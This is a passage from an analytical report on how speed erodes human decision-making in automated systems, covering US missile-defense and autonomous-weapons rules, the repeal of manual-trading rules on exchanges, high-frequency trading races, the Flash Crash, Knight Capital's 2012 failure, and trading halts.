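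Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, could be the first real test. MeriTalk calls space-based interceptors a key component and reports that Representative Seth Moulton tried to block their funding until the administration provided a detailed plan, but failed. Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch* reports that House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a defense bill that would write the program into law, so a later president could not end it by executive order.

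Section 224 would be hard to obey on Lamb's timetable, described earlier. The Hwasong-18's engines burn for 158 seconds, and the defense needs 120 to 150 of those seconds, which leaves 8 to 38 for a person to approve the shot. That person would have 38 to 68 seconds if they could also use the 30 that Lamb allows for determining whether the launch is an attack.

This is more time than a ship's crew has against a Sunburn missile. But the decision could mean firing at another country's rocket shortly after takeoff, when it might still be a satellite launch. Someone with enough authority would have to be ready at all times. A missile that burned for only 60 seconds, like the Midgetman, would leave no time to decide before its engines stopped.

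Congress could respond by repealing the section, or the Pentagon could give up on intercepting the fastest-burning missiles in the boost phase. Officials might instead reinterpret the law, arguing that a commander who switches the system on during a crisis has made an affirmative human decision, much as an Aegis captain does by activating Auto-Special. The section requires the decision before the defenses start to fire, but it does not specify how long before, whether each missile needs a separate decision, or which level of authority is "appropriate". Under this reading, a system could comply with the law even if nobody judged the particular launch. Outsiders would find this change the hardest to notice because the text of the law would stay the same.

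### Drones and the debate of 2026

The exemption in Directive 3000.09 can also spread without new wording, because neither version defines "time-critical," "saturation" or "local defense." Twenty drones attacking a base together are clearly a saturation attack, but a single drone that takes nearly two minutes to arrive is a much more doubtful case. Because the exemption depends on intended use, a developer can claim it for a gun by saying that the gun is meant for swarms. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt purposes without approval, but in practice the crew has to judge whether an attack is urgent enough when the gun is already switched on.

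The US Army's written rules for short-range air defense keep human judgment in the process, since the field manual cited earlier requires crews to identify every aircraft visually before firing. The pressure in 2026 has been on procurement. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Faster procurement does not by itself remove anyone from the decision to fire, but if a weapon already skips senior review, officials would examine what its operator can still stop during the ordinary approval process.

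Two other moves that year were also general. In June, Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In December, a Pentagon memo set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

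Neither goal determines who must approve a shot. A command devoted to autonomous warfare would have an incentive to find more uses for autonomous weapons. It could also build the expertise that Patriot crews lacked in 2003, if it kept people in their jobs long enough.

A reported change to American targeting doctrine bears more directly on the human role and concerns attack as well as defense. The report deserves caution because it comes from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, whose *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) summarizes Western press reports. According to Sputnik, the doctrine states that humans initiate actions under current rules, but foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. That could shift people from in the loop to on the loop.

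The reported reasons are the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI. If the account is accurate, planners are applying an argument from missile defense to operations where the attacker can often choose when to act.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's June 2026 draft would write the human-judgment standard and the review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish either by rewriting its own directive. If the final act also fixed the list of exemptions, the Pentagon could not widen that list by itself.

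The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If crews reported honestly, the repository could supply some of the missing evidence on how often a supervisor stops a wrong shot. The draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Whether defensive exceptions set a precedent

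People who think the exceptions have stayed confined can point out that the Navy has had the Phalanx gun since 1980, yet the Pentagon's exemption for lethal autonomous weapons still covers only supervised defenses that don't select people as targets. Although the Pentagon accepted automatic defense, it never fielded LOCAAS, a munition it tested for automatic search and attack, because of the risk of hitting the wrong target.

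The opposing view is that defensive systems made it easier for autonomous weapons to spread. Bode and Watts argue that states came to treat a reduced human role as normal through decades of operating air defenses. Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The revision is a good example for this side, even though each change has a sensible military purpose. An exempt weapon may now be far from its supervisor, or defend a vessel with nobody aboard even when there is no saturation attack, so it no longer needs all the features that made Phalanx relatively easy to accept.

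In the written record, the exemption has spread to more places to defend and more ways to defend them, but not to unsupervised weapons or the selection of people as targets. It is harder to show that the older defenses caused the interest in autonomous attack, because jamming and competition with rivals would push armed forces in that direction even if nobody had built Phalanx. There would be stronger evidence of a precedent if officials had cited the old defensive weapons to justify a new attack weapon. The reasons Sputnik attributes to the targeting doctrine are about future wars and rivals instead.

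## How exchanges gave up manual trading

On a stock or options exchange, a faster trader can take the trade that a slower one wanted. This direct competition makes trading the best place to test whether speed shrinks the decision window, whether keeping a human decision puts people at a disadvantage, and whether authority then passes to machines. American exchanges must also explain their rule changes in filings with the SEC, so their reasons are on record.

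### Rules that required a hand on the keyboard

In 1987 Nasdaq had no trading floor, and its users entered orders at terminals. That year Thomas Peterffy, a trader and programmer, connected a Nasdaq terminal to his own computer, which then traded without anyone typing. He told Kestenbaum (2015), in *We Built A Robot That Types*, that a Nasdaq official came to see how one terminal could trade so much. The official later ruled that all orders had to go through the keyboard and gave Peterffy a week to comply. Peterffy's engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the orders and, according to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down* (2012), sounded like a machine gun on busy days.

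This is Peterffy's own account, but it shows a weakness in Nasdaq's rule: a machine could comply with it because it required a particular device rather than a human decision. In the 1990s exchanges began to let traders connect their computers directly.

The options exchanges were more explicit. Rule 6.8A of the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), which the SEC approved in September 2000, required "manual input" in nearly the same words as the International Securities Exchange's Rule 717(f). The CBOE rule covered only orders that the exchange's computer would otherwise have executed automatically. A customer could still send a computer-generated order to the floor by telephone or through a member firm's network, and a broker there would call it out to the traders. A person therefore had to either enter the order manually or handle it on the floor.

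The purpose was to protect market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at prices they display. Suppose a market maker offers an option at $2.00 and the underlying stock jumps, making the option worth $2.10. If a customer's computer buys ten contracts, each covering 100 shares, before the market maker changes the price, the customer gains $100 at the market maker's expense. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000) accepted that automated customers could otherwise gain "a significant advantage over market makers", on whom the exchange depended. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2004), the International Securities Exchange added that it wanted to stop customers from using computers to act like market makers without accepting a market maker's obligations.

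Both exchanges used the slowness of typing to handicap one group of traders. Neither argued that a person would make better trading decisions. The rules in effect required a human decision, since someone had to approve each order, but their supporters had no reason to keep the rules once the handicap stopped being useful.

The handicap was also easy to reduce. In 2000 Susquehanna, a trading firm that supported the Chicago rule, warned that professionals could let a computer choose the trade and have a person press one key to send it. Based on the laboratory reaction times given earlier, a trader pressing a key on cue would lose about a quarter of a second. That trader would decide nothing, which is the simplest form of nominal control. The exchange agreed that the practice could undermine its rule and said it could issue a clarification if necessary. Three years later Susquehanna asked regulators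 to count the practice, by then called "queue-trading", as electronic under a similar rule in Philadelphia.

### Why the exchanges dropped the rules

The Philadelphia Stock Exchange was the first options exchange to repeal its ban, in October 2003. Three others followed within 18 months. Nasdaq and its parent, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), removed related limits on market makers who let computers update their displayed prices.

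| Restriction | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, computer-generated orders | Repealed October 2003 | Better systems had narrowed customers' speed advantage; a "competitive initiative" |
| International Securities Exchange, computer-generated orders | Loosened August 2004, repealed March 2005 | The first exempted orders could not imitate market making; the remaining ban was unnecessary |
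| NASD, automated quotes in stocks listed on other exchanges | Repealed November 2004 | Computer capacity was no longer short |
| CBOE, computer-generated orders | Repealed January 2005 | Market makers could manage their exposure faster |
| Nasdaq, automated quotes in its own stocks | Loosened early 2005 | Computer capacity was no longer short |
| Pacific Exchange, computer-generated orders | Repealed April 2005 | Market makers could manage their exposure faster |

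Only Philadelphia explicitly cited competition. The Pacific Exchange, in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Pacific Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2005), hoped that repeal would bring easier access and more liquidity, meaning more willing buyers and sellers, which exchanges compete for. It also cited the earlier repeals in Philadelphia and Chicago, but this is weak evidence that it felt pressure from those exchanges, because an exchange that copied an approved rule change could ask the SEC to waive the usual 30-day wait.

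The circumstances suggest more pressure than the filings show. The SEC's *Concept Release* on options markets explains that few stock options were listed on several exchanges until 1999. After that, customers who disliked one exchange's rules could often trade the same option elsewhere. William Brodsky, who ran the CBOE, recalled in a 2010 interview with the SEC Historical Society that he would not let the exchange "slide into an abyss" to protect its floor traders' short-term income. When the SEC approved a new rival called BOX, Brodsky said that other exchanges would be "forced to adopt similar measures", according to Finextra's *CBOE and Philadelphia to follow BOX model*. He was talking about how BOX priced trades, not manual entry, but he clearly thought one exchange's rules could force another to change its own.

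The two trading firms that commented on Philadelphia's proposal to repeal the ban disagreed. According to the SEC (2003), Peterffy's company, Interactive Brokers, argued that the ban protected only traders who had not invested in good systems and led others to add manual steps that caused errors. Susquehanna opposed the repeal, warning that without the ban, any mistake or delay in a market maker's price would bring an instant loss, so market makers would offer to trade less. The SEC sided with Interactive Brokers, expecting faster trading and a smaller gap between buying and selling prices.

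Speed drove these repeals, but in an unexpected order. The exchanges gave market makers better machines before they stopped restricting customers' machines. In the SEC notice on Rule 6.8A, the Chicago exchange said that market makers had once needed the rule to avoid "excessive exposure" but no longer did. Under the third premise, authority passes to machines because keeping it with people is a disadvantage. Here, customers kept the human step, at a real disadvantage, for as long as market makers needed them to, and dropped it after the market makers had automated too.

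Some speed limits remained after exchanges stopped requiring manual trading. Philadelphia still barred firms from entering more than one order in the same option for the same account within 15 seconds, and Chicago had a similar limit for some traders. A computer can obey such a limit as easily as a person can, so the limit protects market makers from a flood of orders without requiring a human decision.

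The NASD's limits, by contrast, began with a shortage of computer capacity. One rule prohibited market makers from automatically moving their prices away from the best available "without cognizable human intervention". The SEC (2004) had allowed some automated quoting under an exemption since February 2000, renewed it every year, and knew of no harm from it when it approved the rule's repeal. For its own stocks, Nasdaq first required market makers to apply for approval. In 2003 it let them go ahead after five days' notice, and by 2005 it no longer required an application. The SEC (2005) reports that Nasdaq had never rejected one. An exception grew until it replaced the rule, as the fifth premise predicts, but cheaper computing explains this better than urgency does. Nasdaq kept the power to temporarily restrict automated orders that endangered its systems.

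### When slowness was profitable

The second premise, that keeping the human decision puts whoever keeps it at a disadvantage, was often false on a trading floor, where the dealer kept the decision and the customer paid for the delay. According to a paper from Interactive Brokers, dealers on manual markets saw orders before others did and could take up to 90 seconds to decide whether to trade. They could accept the order if the price moved their way in the meantime and decline it otherwise. Even a few seconds of this discretion produced substantial profits, according to the paper. Interactive Brokers had an obvious interest in automation, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

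An exchange with enough market power could keep such an arrangement going for decades. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes a network that carried orders electronically between stock exchanges from the late 1970s. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the orders came out on paper and went to a specialist, the dealer who managed trading in a particular stock. One participant said the exchanges could certainly have automated this, but the NYSE "didn't want to."

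Nasdaq's market makers lost their discretion sooner. During the crash of October 1987, many of them withdrew from the market, and the next year Nasdaq required them to accept small orders automatically. According to the SEC Historical Society, day traders nicknamed "SOES bandits", after the Small Order Execution System, then traded ahead of market makers who were slow to update their prices. Market makers had previously been able to think about each small order, but now they had to update their prices before the fastest day traders acted.

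### Regulation NMS and the New York floor

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the national stock market, over the dissent of two of its five commissioners. The regulation's order protection rule requires trading venues to prevent trades at prices worse than the best "protected" quotes elsewhere. A quote is protected only if it is automated, meaning that the exchange displaying it can fill an incoming order immediately, with no human discretion after the order arrives.

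Suppose an NYSE specialist offers a stock at $20.00 and an automated exchange offers it at $20.01. Under the older rules, the automated exchange might have to send a buy order to New York for the better price and wait for a person to respond. Regulation NMS no longer protected manual quotes, so if the specialist's quote was manual, the automated exchange could fill the order at $20.01 at once. Specialists could still decide by hand, and brokers still had a duty to seek good prices for their customers.

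Electronic markets had been winning business from the floor for years, and that rivalry helped persuade the SEC to act. But the SEC had authority over every exchange and could have given all of them the same few seconds to respond. It chose to favor speed, so human decisions on the NYSE were at a disadvantage partly because of the law, not because of competition alone.

The NYSE responded with its Hybrid Market, introduced mainly in late 2006 and early 2007, which greatly expanded automatic execution but kept specialists and floor brokers for some trades. *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) compared trading before and after the change. The time to execute a market order fell from about ten seconds to less than one. Prices reflected information more efficiently, but the cost of trading immediately rose because people who offered to trade lost more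 often to better-informed traders.

Even so, the NYSE's share of the volume in its own listed stocks fell from 79 percent in January 2005 to 25 percent in October 2009, according to a review of stock trading that the SEC published in 2010. These figures cover the whole exchange, including its computers, so they do not isolate the floor's share, but they show that automating was not enough to keep customers from leaving. In 2008 the exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", who no longer got an early look at incoming orders. That took away most of the advantage that had made slow decisions profitable.

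The order protection rule has since come under review. Paul Atkins, one of the two dissenters in 2005, became chairman of the SEC in 2025, and the agency held a roundtable on the rule that September. Removing the rule would end the legal preference for automated quotes, but it would not bring back the ten-second trade, because investors and brokers have built their systems around immediate responses. An exchange that made them wait for a person would have to offer something in return.

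### Why each firm buys speed

Once computers had replaced people in most trades, trading firms began racing each other. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models why they do so even when it makes all of them worse off. The model depends on exchanges handling orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news changes a stock's value, every displayed price is briefly wrong, and the firm that displayed a price hurries to cancel it while its rivals hurry to trade at it.

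In a hypothetical example, five equally fast firms trade a stock. One offers 100 shares at $10.01, and news then raises their value to $10.06, so whoever buys them gains $5. The firm that made the offer tries to cancel it while the other four try to buy, and each of the five messages has a one in five chance of arriving first. The firm therefore cancels in time only once in five attempts and loses an average of $4 each time such news arrives, even though it is as fast and well informed as its rivals.

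If there are 1,000 such events a day, each of the four rivals earns $1,000 and the firm making the offers loses $4,000. That firm will keep making offers only if it does as well as its rivals, so it has to earn $5,000 a day from ordinary investors by charging a wider spread between its buying and selling prices. Each of the five firms then ends up with $1,000.

Now suppose that a faster connection costs $600 a day and wins every race against a slower one. If the spread stays the same, one firm's daily profit depends on its own choice and on what the other four do:

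| | The other four stay slow | The other four buy speed |
|---|---|---|
| This firm stays slow | $1,000 | $0 |
| This firm buys speed | $4,400 | $400 |

Buying is better in both columns, so all five firms buy. Each then makes $400 instead of $1,000, and together they spend $3,000 a day without changing their relative speeds. If every firm gave up its connection, each would gain $600, but a firm that did so alone would lose its remaining $400. High profits also attract new firms. The $5,000 can support eight fast firms, which would spend $4,800 of it on their connections. In the model, competition continues until the firms spend everything they take from investors on speed.

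Budish and colleagues also measured how long price gaps lasted between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moves, a trader can profit by buying whichever is briefly cheaper and selling the other. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit on each stayed about the same. One company spent about $300 million on a new cable between the two cities that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

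These figures support the first premise, since rivals did shrink the window. But the 2005 window of 97 milliseconds was already less than half the time people need to press a button in response to a flash. Nobody could have won this race by hand, so the next six years of investment did not take any decisions away from people. Traders had already lost the decision when the windows were seconds long.

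Defenders of fast trading can object that the model covers mainly its waste. Automated market makers are cheaper to run than people, and some of the savings reach investors through narrower spreads. Peterffy agrees that automation made trading much cheaper, but he objects to the race for speed that followed. He told Kestenbaum that shaving three milliseconds off an order "has absolutely no social value." He favors rules to slow trading down, although he knows from building the typing machine that traders find ways around such rules.

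### Races that last a few millionths of a second

Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade, which makes races between firms hard to see. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the messages that firms had sent to the London Stock Exchange about FTSE 350 stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. These messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the researchers could identify moments when several firms went after the same price and at least one was too late.

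For stocks in the FTSE 100, the largest companies, a race took place about once a minute. The most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds. In the time a person in the laboratory took to identify a colored letter, 55,000 to 110,000 races of that length could take place one after another. Races made up about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of all wins and losses.

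A typical race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). Spread over all trading, the races acted like a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent, and that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is less certain than the London ones because it assumes that other markets work similarly. The London count may miss some races, since a firm that expects to lose may not send a message.

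The race persists partly because an investor who loses 50 pence has little reason to demand a different kind of market, while a firm that wins thousands of races a day has good reason to buy the next improvement. A remedy would have to bind all the firms. Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions, so that a firm a few microseconds ahead gains almost nothing. This would stop the waste, but an auction every tenth of a second would still be far too fast for a person to judge each trade.

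### What people still decide

People at trading firms decide what their programs should trade, which prices and signals the programs should respond to, and how much the firm may lose. They also limit the size of each program's orders and positions. This is predelegation, much like an Aegis captain's doctrine statements, except that a trading program runs all day, while the doctrine statements are in effect only when an attack is expected.

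People can also switch a program off, so they are on the loop for the whole strategy but out of the loop for most individual trades. If a faulty program sends 2,000 orders a second and someone takes ten seconds to notice and stop it, it will already have sent 20,000 orders. Limits that the computer enforces before sending each order are therefore more useful than a quick supervisor, as Knight Capital, an American trading firm, learned in 2012.

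Some decisions stayed on the floor. The NYSE's designated market makers still help set opening and closing prices, when many orders meet in a single auction and a few seconds matter less. In March 2020 the exchange closed its floor for about two months because of the pandemic, and trading continued electronically. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared affected stocks with others and found that trading costs and volatility rose without the floor, most strongly around the opening and closing auctions. March 2020 was an unusual time for such a comparison, but the result suggests that human judgment can be valuable when a trade is complicated and traders aren't competing on speed.

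The options exchanges are an even clearer example. The Chicago exchange still has a floor where brokers negotiate large and complex trades in person. BOX, the electronic rival that worried Brodsky, opened its own trading floor in 2017.

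## Market failures at machine speed and the pauses that followed

The sixth premise is that no competitor can restore human decision-making on its own. During the Flash Crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in stocks whose prices were moving too fast so that people could step in, but rival exchanges kept trading by computer.

### The Flash Crash

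The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report. By 2:30 p.m., the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5 percent amid worry about Greek debt. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in stocks it owned.

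The company could choose how much human judgment to use. For an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price, time and volume, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it used a single algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes.

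This method was flawed because heavy trading does not always mean there are many buyers. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the first contracts and soon wanted to sell them. With few other buyers around, the firms began trading the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 9 percent of volume, the algorithm would have had to sell another 2,400 contracts in response to those trades alone.

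The E-mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes and another 1.7 percent in the next 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level. Selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause, and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

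The timing suggests that the pause helped, though buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. The pause lasted five seconds, which is plenty of time for a computer to reset but hardly enough for a person to work out why the market is falling.

### A pause that other exchanges traded around

The NYSE had a different safeguard, which suspended automatic execution in a stock for a time when its price moved too far too quickly, so that more buyers or sellers could arrive and people on the floor could respond. These pauses became much more frequent than usual from about 1 p.m. that day.

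Other exchanges could ignore the NYSE's price in a stock while that stock was in slow mode, because Regulation NMS protected only automated quotes. They could also stop sending orders to any exchange that repeatedly took more than one second to answer, a standard that a person who needs a few seconds to think about each order could never meet. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the NYSE's separate electronic exchange, for this reason shortly before 2:40.

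The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) presented two views of the slow mode. Critics thought it had made the fall worse by sending orders to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Euromoney's *FX comment* agreed with the critics, arguing that such pauses might work when one exchange dominates, but that the combined market share of the NYSE and Nasdaq had dropped from 75 percent to around 50 percent in five years. Defenders thought the pauses had given buyers time to come to the NYSE, where they absorbed some of the selling.

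Which view is right depends on whether sellers waited. Suppose someone wants to sell 1,000 shares. Buyers in New York will take 700 at $30, while buyers elsewhere will take 300 at $30 and the rest at $25. A seller who waits for New York to reopen gets $30 for all 1,000. A seller whose computer immediately sends the order elsewhere gets $25 for 700 of them and pushes down the price everyone else sees.

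The slow mode can't directly explain most of the worst prices. About 70 percent of the securities that lost 60 percent or more were exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks and usually track an index. Almost all of them were listed on NYSE Arca, which did not use these pauses. The slow mode could still have hurt these funds indirectly, since a fund's price tends to follow the prices of the stocks it holds.

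But the pause did not protect the wider market either. The NYSE handled only about a quarter of the trading in its own listed stocks, so it could restore a human decision on its own floor but not in other venues. The CME could stop all trading in the E-mini because the contract traded nowhere else. Similarly, the Air Force had operational control of the Army's Patriot units in 2003 and could require its own approval for every shot because no rival could fire instead. The sixth premise therefore holds best where customers can go elsewhere and poorly where one institution controls the action.

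### When many firms stopped at once

Many trading firms' own systems also paused automatically at about 2:45 because prices had moved beyond preset limits, and people had to decide whether to resume. They wondered whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about.

Many traders cut back, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. As buyers disappeared, some orders to sell at any price could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post because they are required to quote. A few shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

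More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, and most securities had returned to normal by 3:00. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier levels.

Each firm that paused restored a human decision on its own, which probably protected the firm. The harm fell on investors whose orders were still in the market. This problem differs from the one in the sixth premise, where the firm that slows down loses. A pause that applies to everyone avoids the harm to investors because nobody can sell while the buyers are thinking.

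### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed stocks, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the error to code the firm had stopped using in 2003.

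Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The old code, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete the old code, but a technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

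On the morning of August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning.

Knight's staff had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., the firm's systems sent 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled" to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

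At the open, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up. Their main monitoring tool depended entirely on people watching it and gave no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits that applied, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While the router was still sending orders, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

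Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so even a good supervisor would have let large positions build up before stopping them. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. At the average pace, an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within a second. Someone who took ten seconds to notice the problem and disconnect the router would have let through about $25 million in positions, and someone who took a minute, about $150 million.

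Speed does not explain why the error lasted 45 minutes. Disconnecting the router after five minutes would have avoided most of the unwanted positions, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Human judgment would have been most useful before the market opened, when a second technician could have taken an hour to check the eight servers.

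### Controls inside the firm

Regulators and exchanges have used several restraints against such failures. These restraints differ in whether they apply to all competitors and in which decisions they leave to people.

| Restraint | Whom it binds | What a person decides while it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits, US | Every broker with direct access to an exchange | Nothing about an order within the limits, which staff set beforehand |
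| Kill switch, EU | Every algorithmic trading firm | Whether to cancel the firm's orders |
| Price bands for single stocks, US | Every stock exchange | Nothing unless trading pauses, when traders can reconsider |
| Market-wide halts, US | Every stock and options exchange | Traders can reconsider for 15 minutes |
| IEX's 350-microsecond delay | One exchange | Nothing |
| Frequent batch auctions | One exchange, unless a regulator requires them everywhere | Nothing |

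The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. It requires a broker's computer to check each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an abnormal price or size, or looks like a duplicate. Skipping the checks would make a broker slightly faster, so brokers acting alone would be tempted to drop them. Requiring the checks of every broker removes that temptation as long as the SEC enforces the rule.

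The Knight case shows how much the rule depends on firms' compliance. Knight's staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if its router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

European Union rules in force since January 2018 also require a kill switch, which must let a firm that trades by algorithm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. A person can still decide to stop trading, but has to realize that the switch is needed, and it cannot undo completed trades. The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average pace, a firm could still make more than 7,000 trades in those five seconds.

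### Pauses that bind every exchange

Soon after the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any covered stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The pause applied on every US stock market at once, so orders could no longer move to another exchange.

Price bands began replacing this system in 2013. A computer sets a range around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5 percent either way for large companies, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. One mistaken order therefore can't push the price to a penny, and people get time to think only when the imbalance persists.

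*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested price limits and trading halts on simulated traders. The two were about equally good at preventing a fall in prices when they allowed the same price change over the same period. The falls came from erroneous orders, so the result may not apply when prices fall because of bad news.

Exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6 percent in one day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. The Flash Crash did not trigger the halts because the Dow fell about 9 percent and the lowest threshold was then 10 percent.

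The first halt in the 1988 rules lasted an hour. In 1996 the exchanges cut it to half an hour, a change that the SEC approved and that reflected better technology for handling large order imbalances. The halt still exists almost four decades after it was introduced, but it now gives people 15 minutes to think.

Market declines reached the 7 percent threshold and triggered trading halts four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On March 16, the market reached the threshold one second after opening, before most stocks in the index had completed their opening auctions. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and industry advisers, found that the halts worked as intended for more than 9,000 securities.

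The CME still had to stop futures trading by hand because it did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff listened to a conference call with the stock exchanges and then halted trading, which took about a minute each time. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, a small number compared with 2010, when tens of thousands of E-minis traded in seconds.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had designed the system or traded under it, but other research partly supports that conclusion. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

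### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A halt can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop, a problem economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with falling stocks. If enough people do this, they push the price to the threshold that triggers the halt.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as prices near the threshold for a halt. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that Chen and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. This is evidence for the effect, but large falls tend to be volatile even where no halt is possible, so some of the pattern might have appeared without circuit breakers. In the model, halts can make investors better off overall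 if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and worse off if people mainly trade to share risk.

The most discouraging example is China, which introduced a halt at a 5 percent fall in January 2016, though its market was more volatile than the American one. The halt took effect on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts had failed to stabilize the market and had delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. The first American halt, in October 1997, was also discouraging. The Dow had fallen 350 points when trading stopped, and it fell another 200 within 24 minutes of reopening, which closed the market for the day. The working group accepts that setting the two thresholds so close together may have added to the selling.

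The evidence from March 2020 conflicts on whether circuit breakers have a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, while *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The working group argued against a magnet effect because the index kept falling after each halt and reached a different low each day. This argument is weak because the effect concerns how people trade before a halt, not where the price ends up afterwards.

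*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets and found no such effect. The result may differ from China's because these closures were shorter, and an investor has little reason to panic about being locked in for a few minutes. If so, a longer halt gives people more time to decide but also a stronger reason to sell beforehand. Chen recommends thresholds wide enough for the market's normal volatility, and thinks regulators should look for signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

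### Exchanges that slow themselves down

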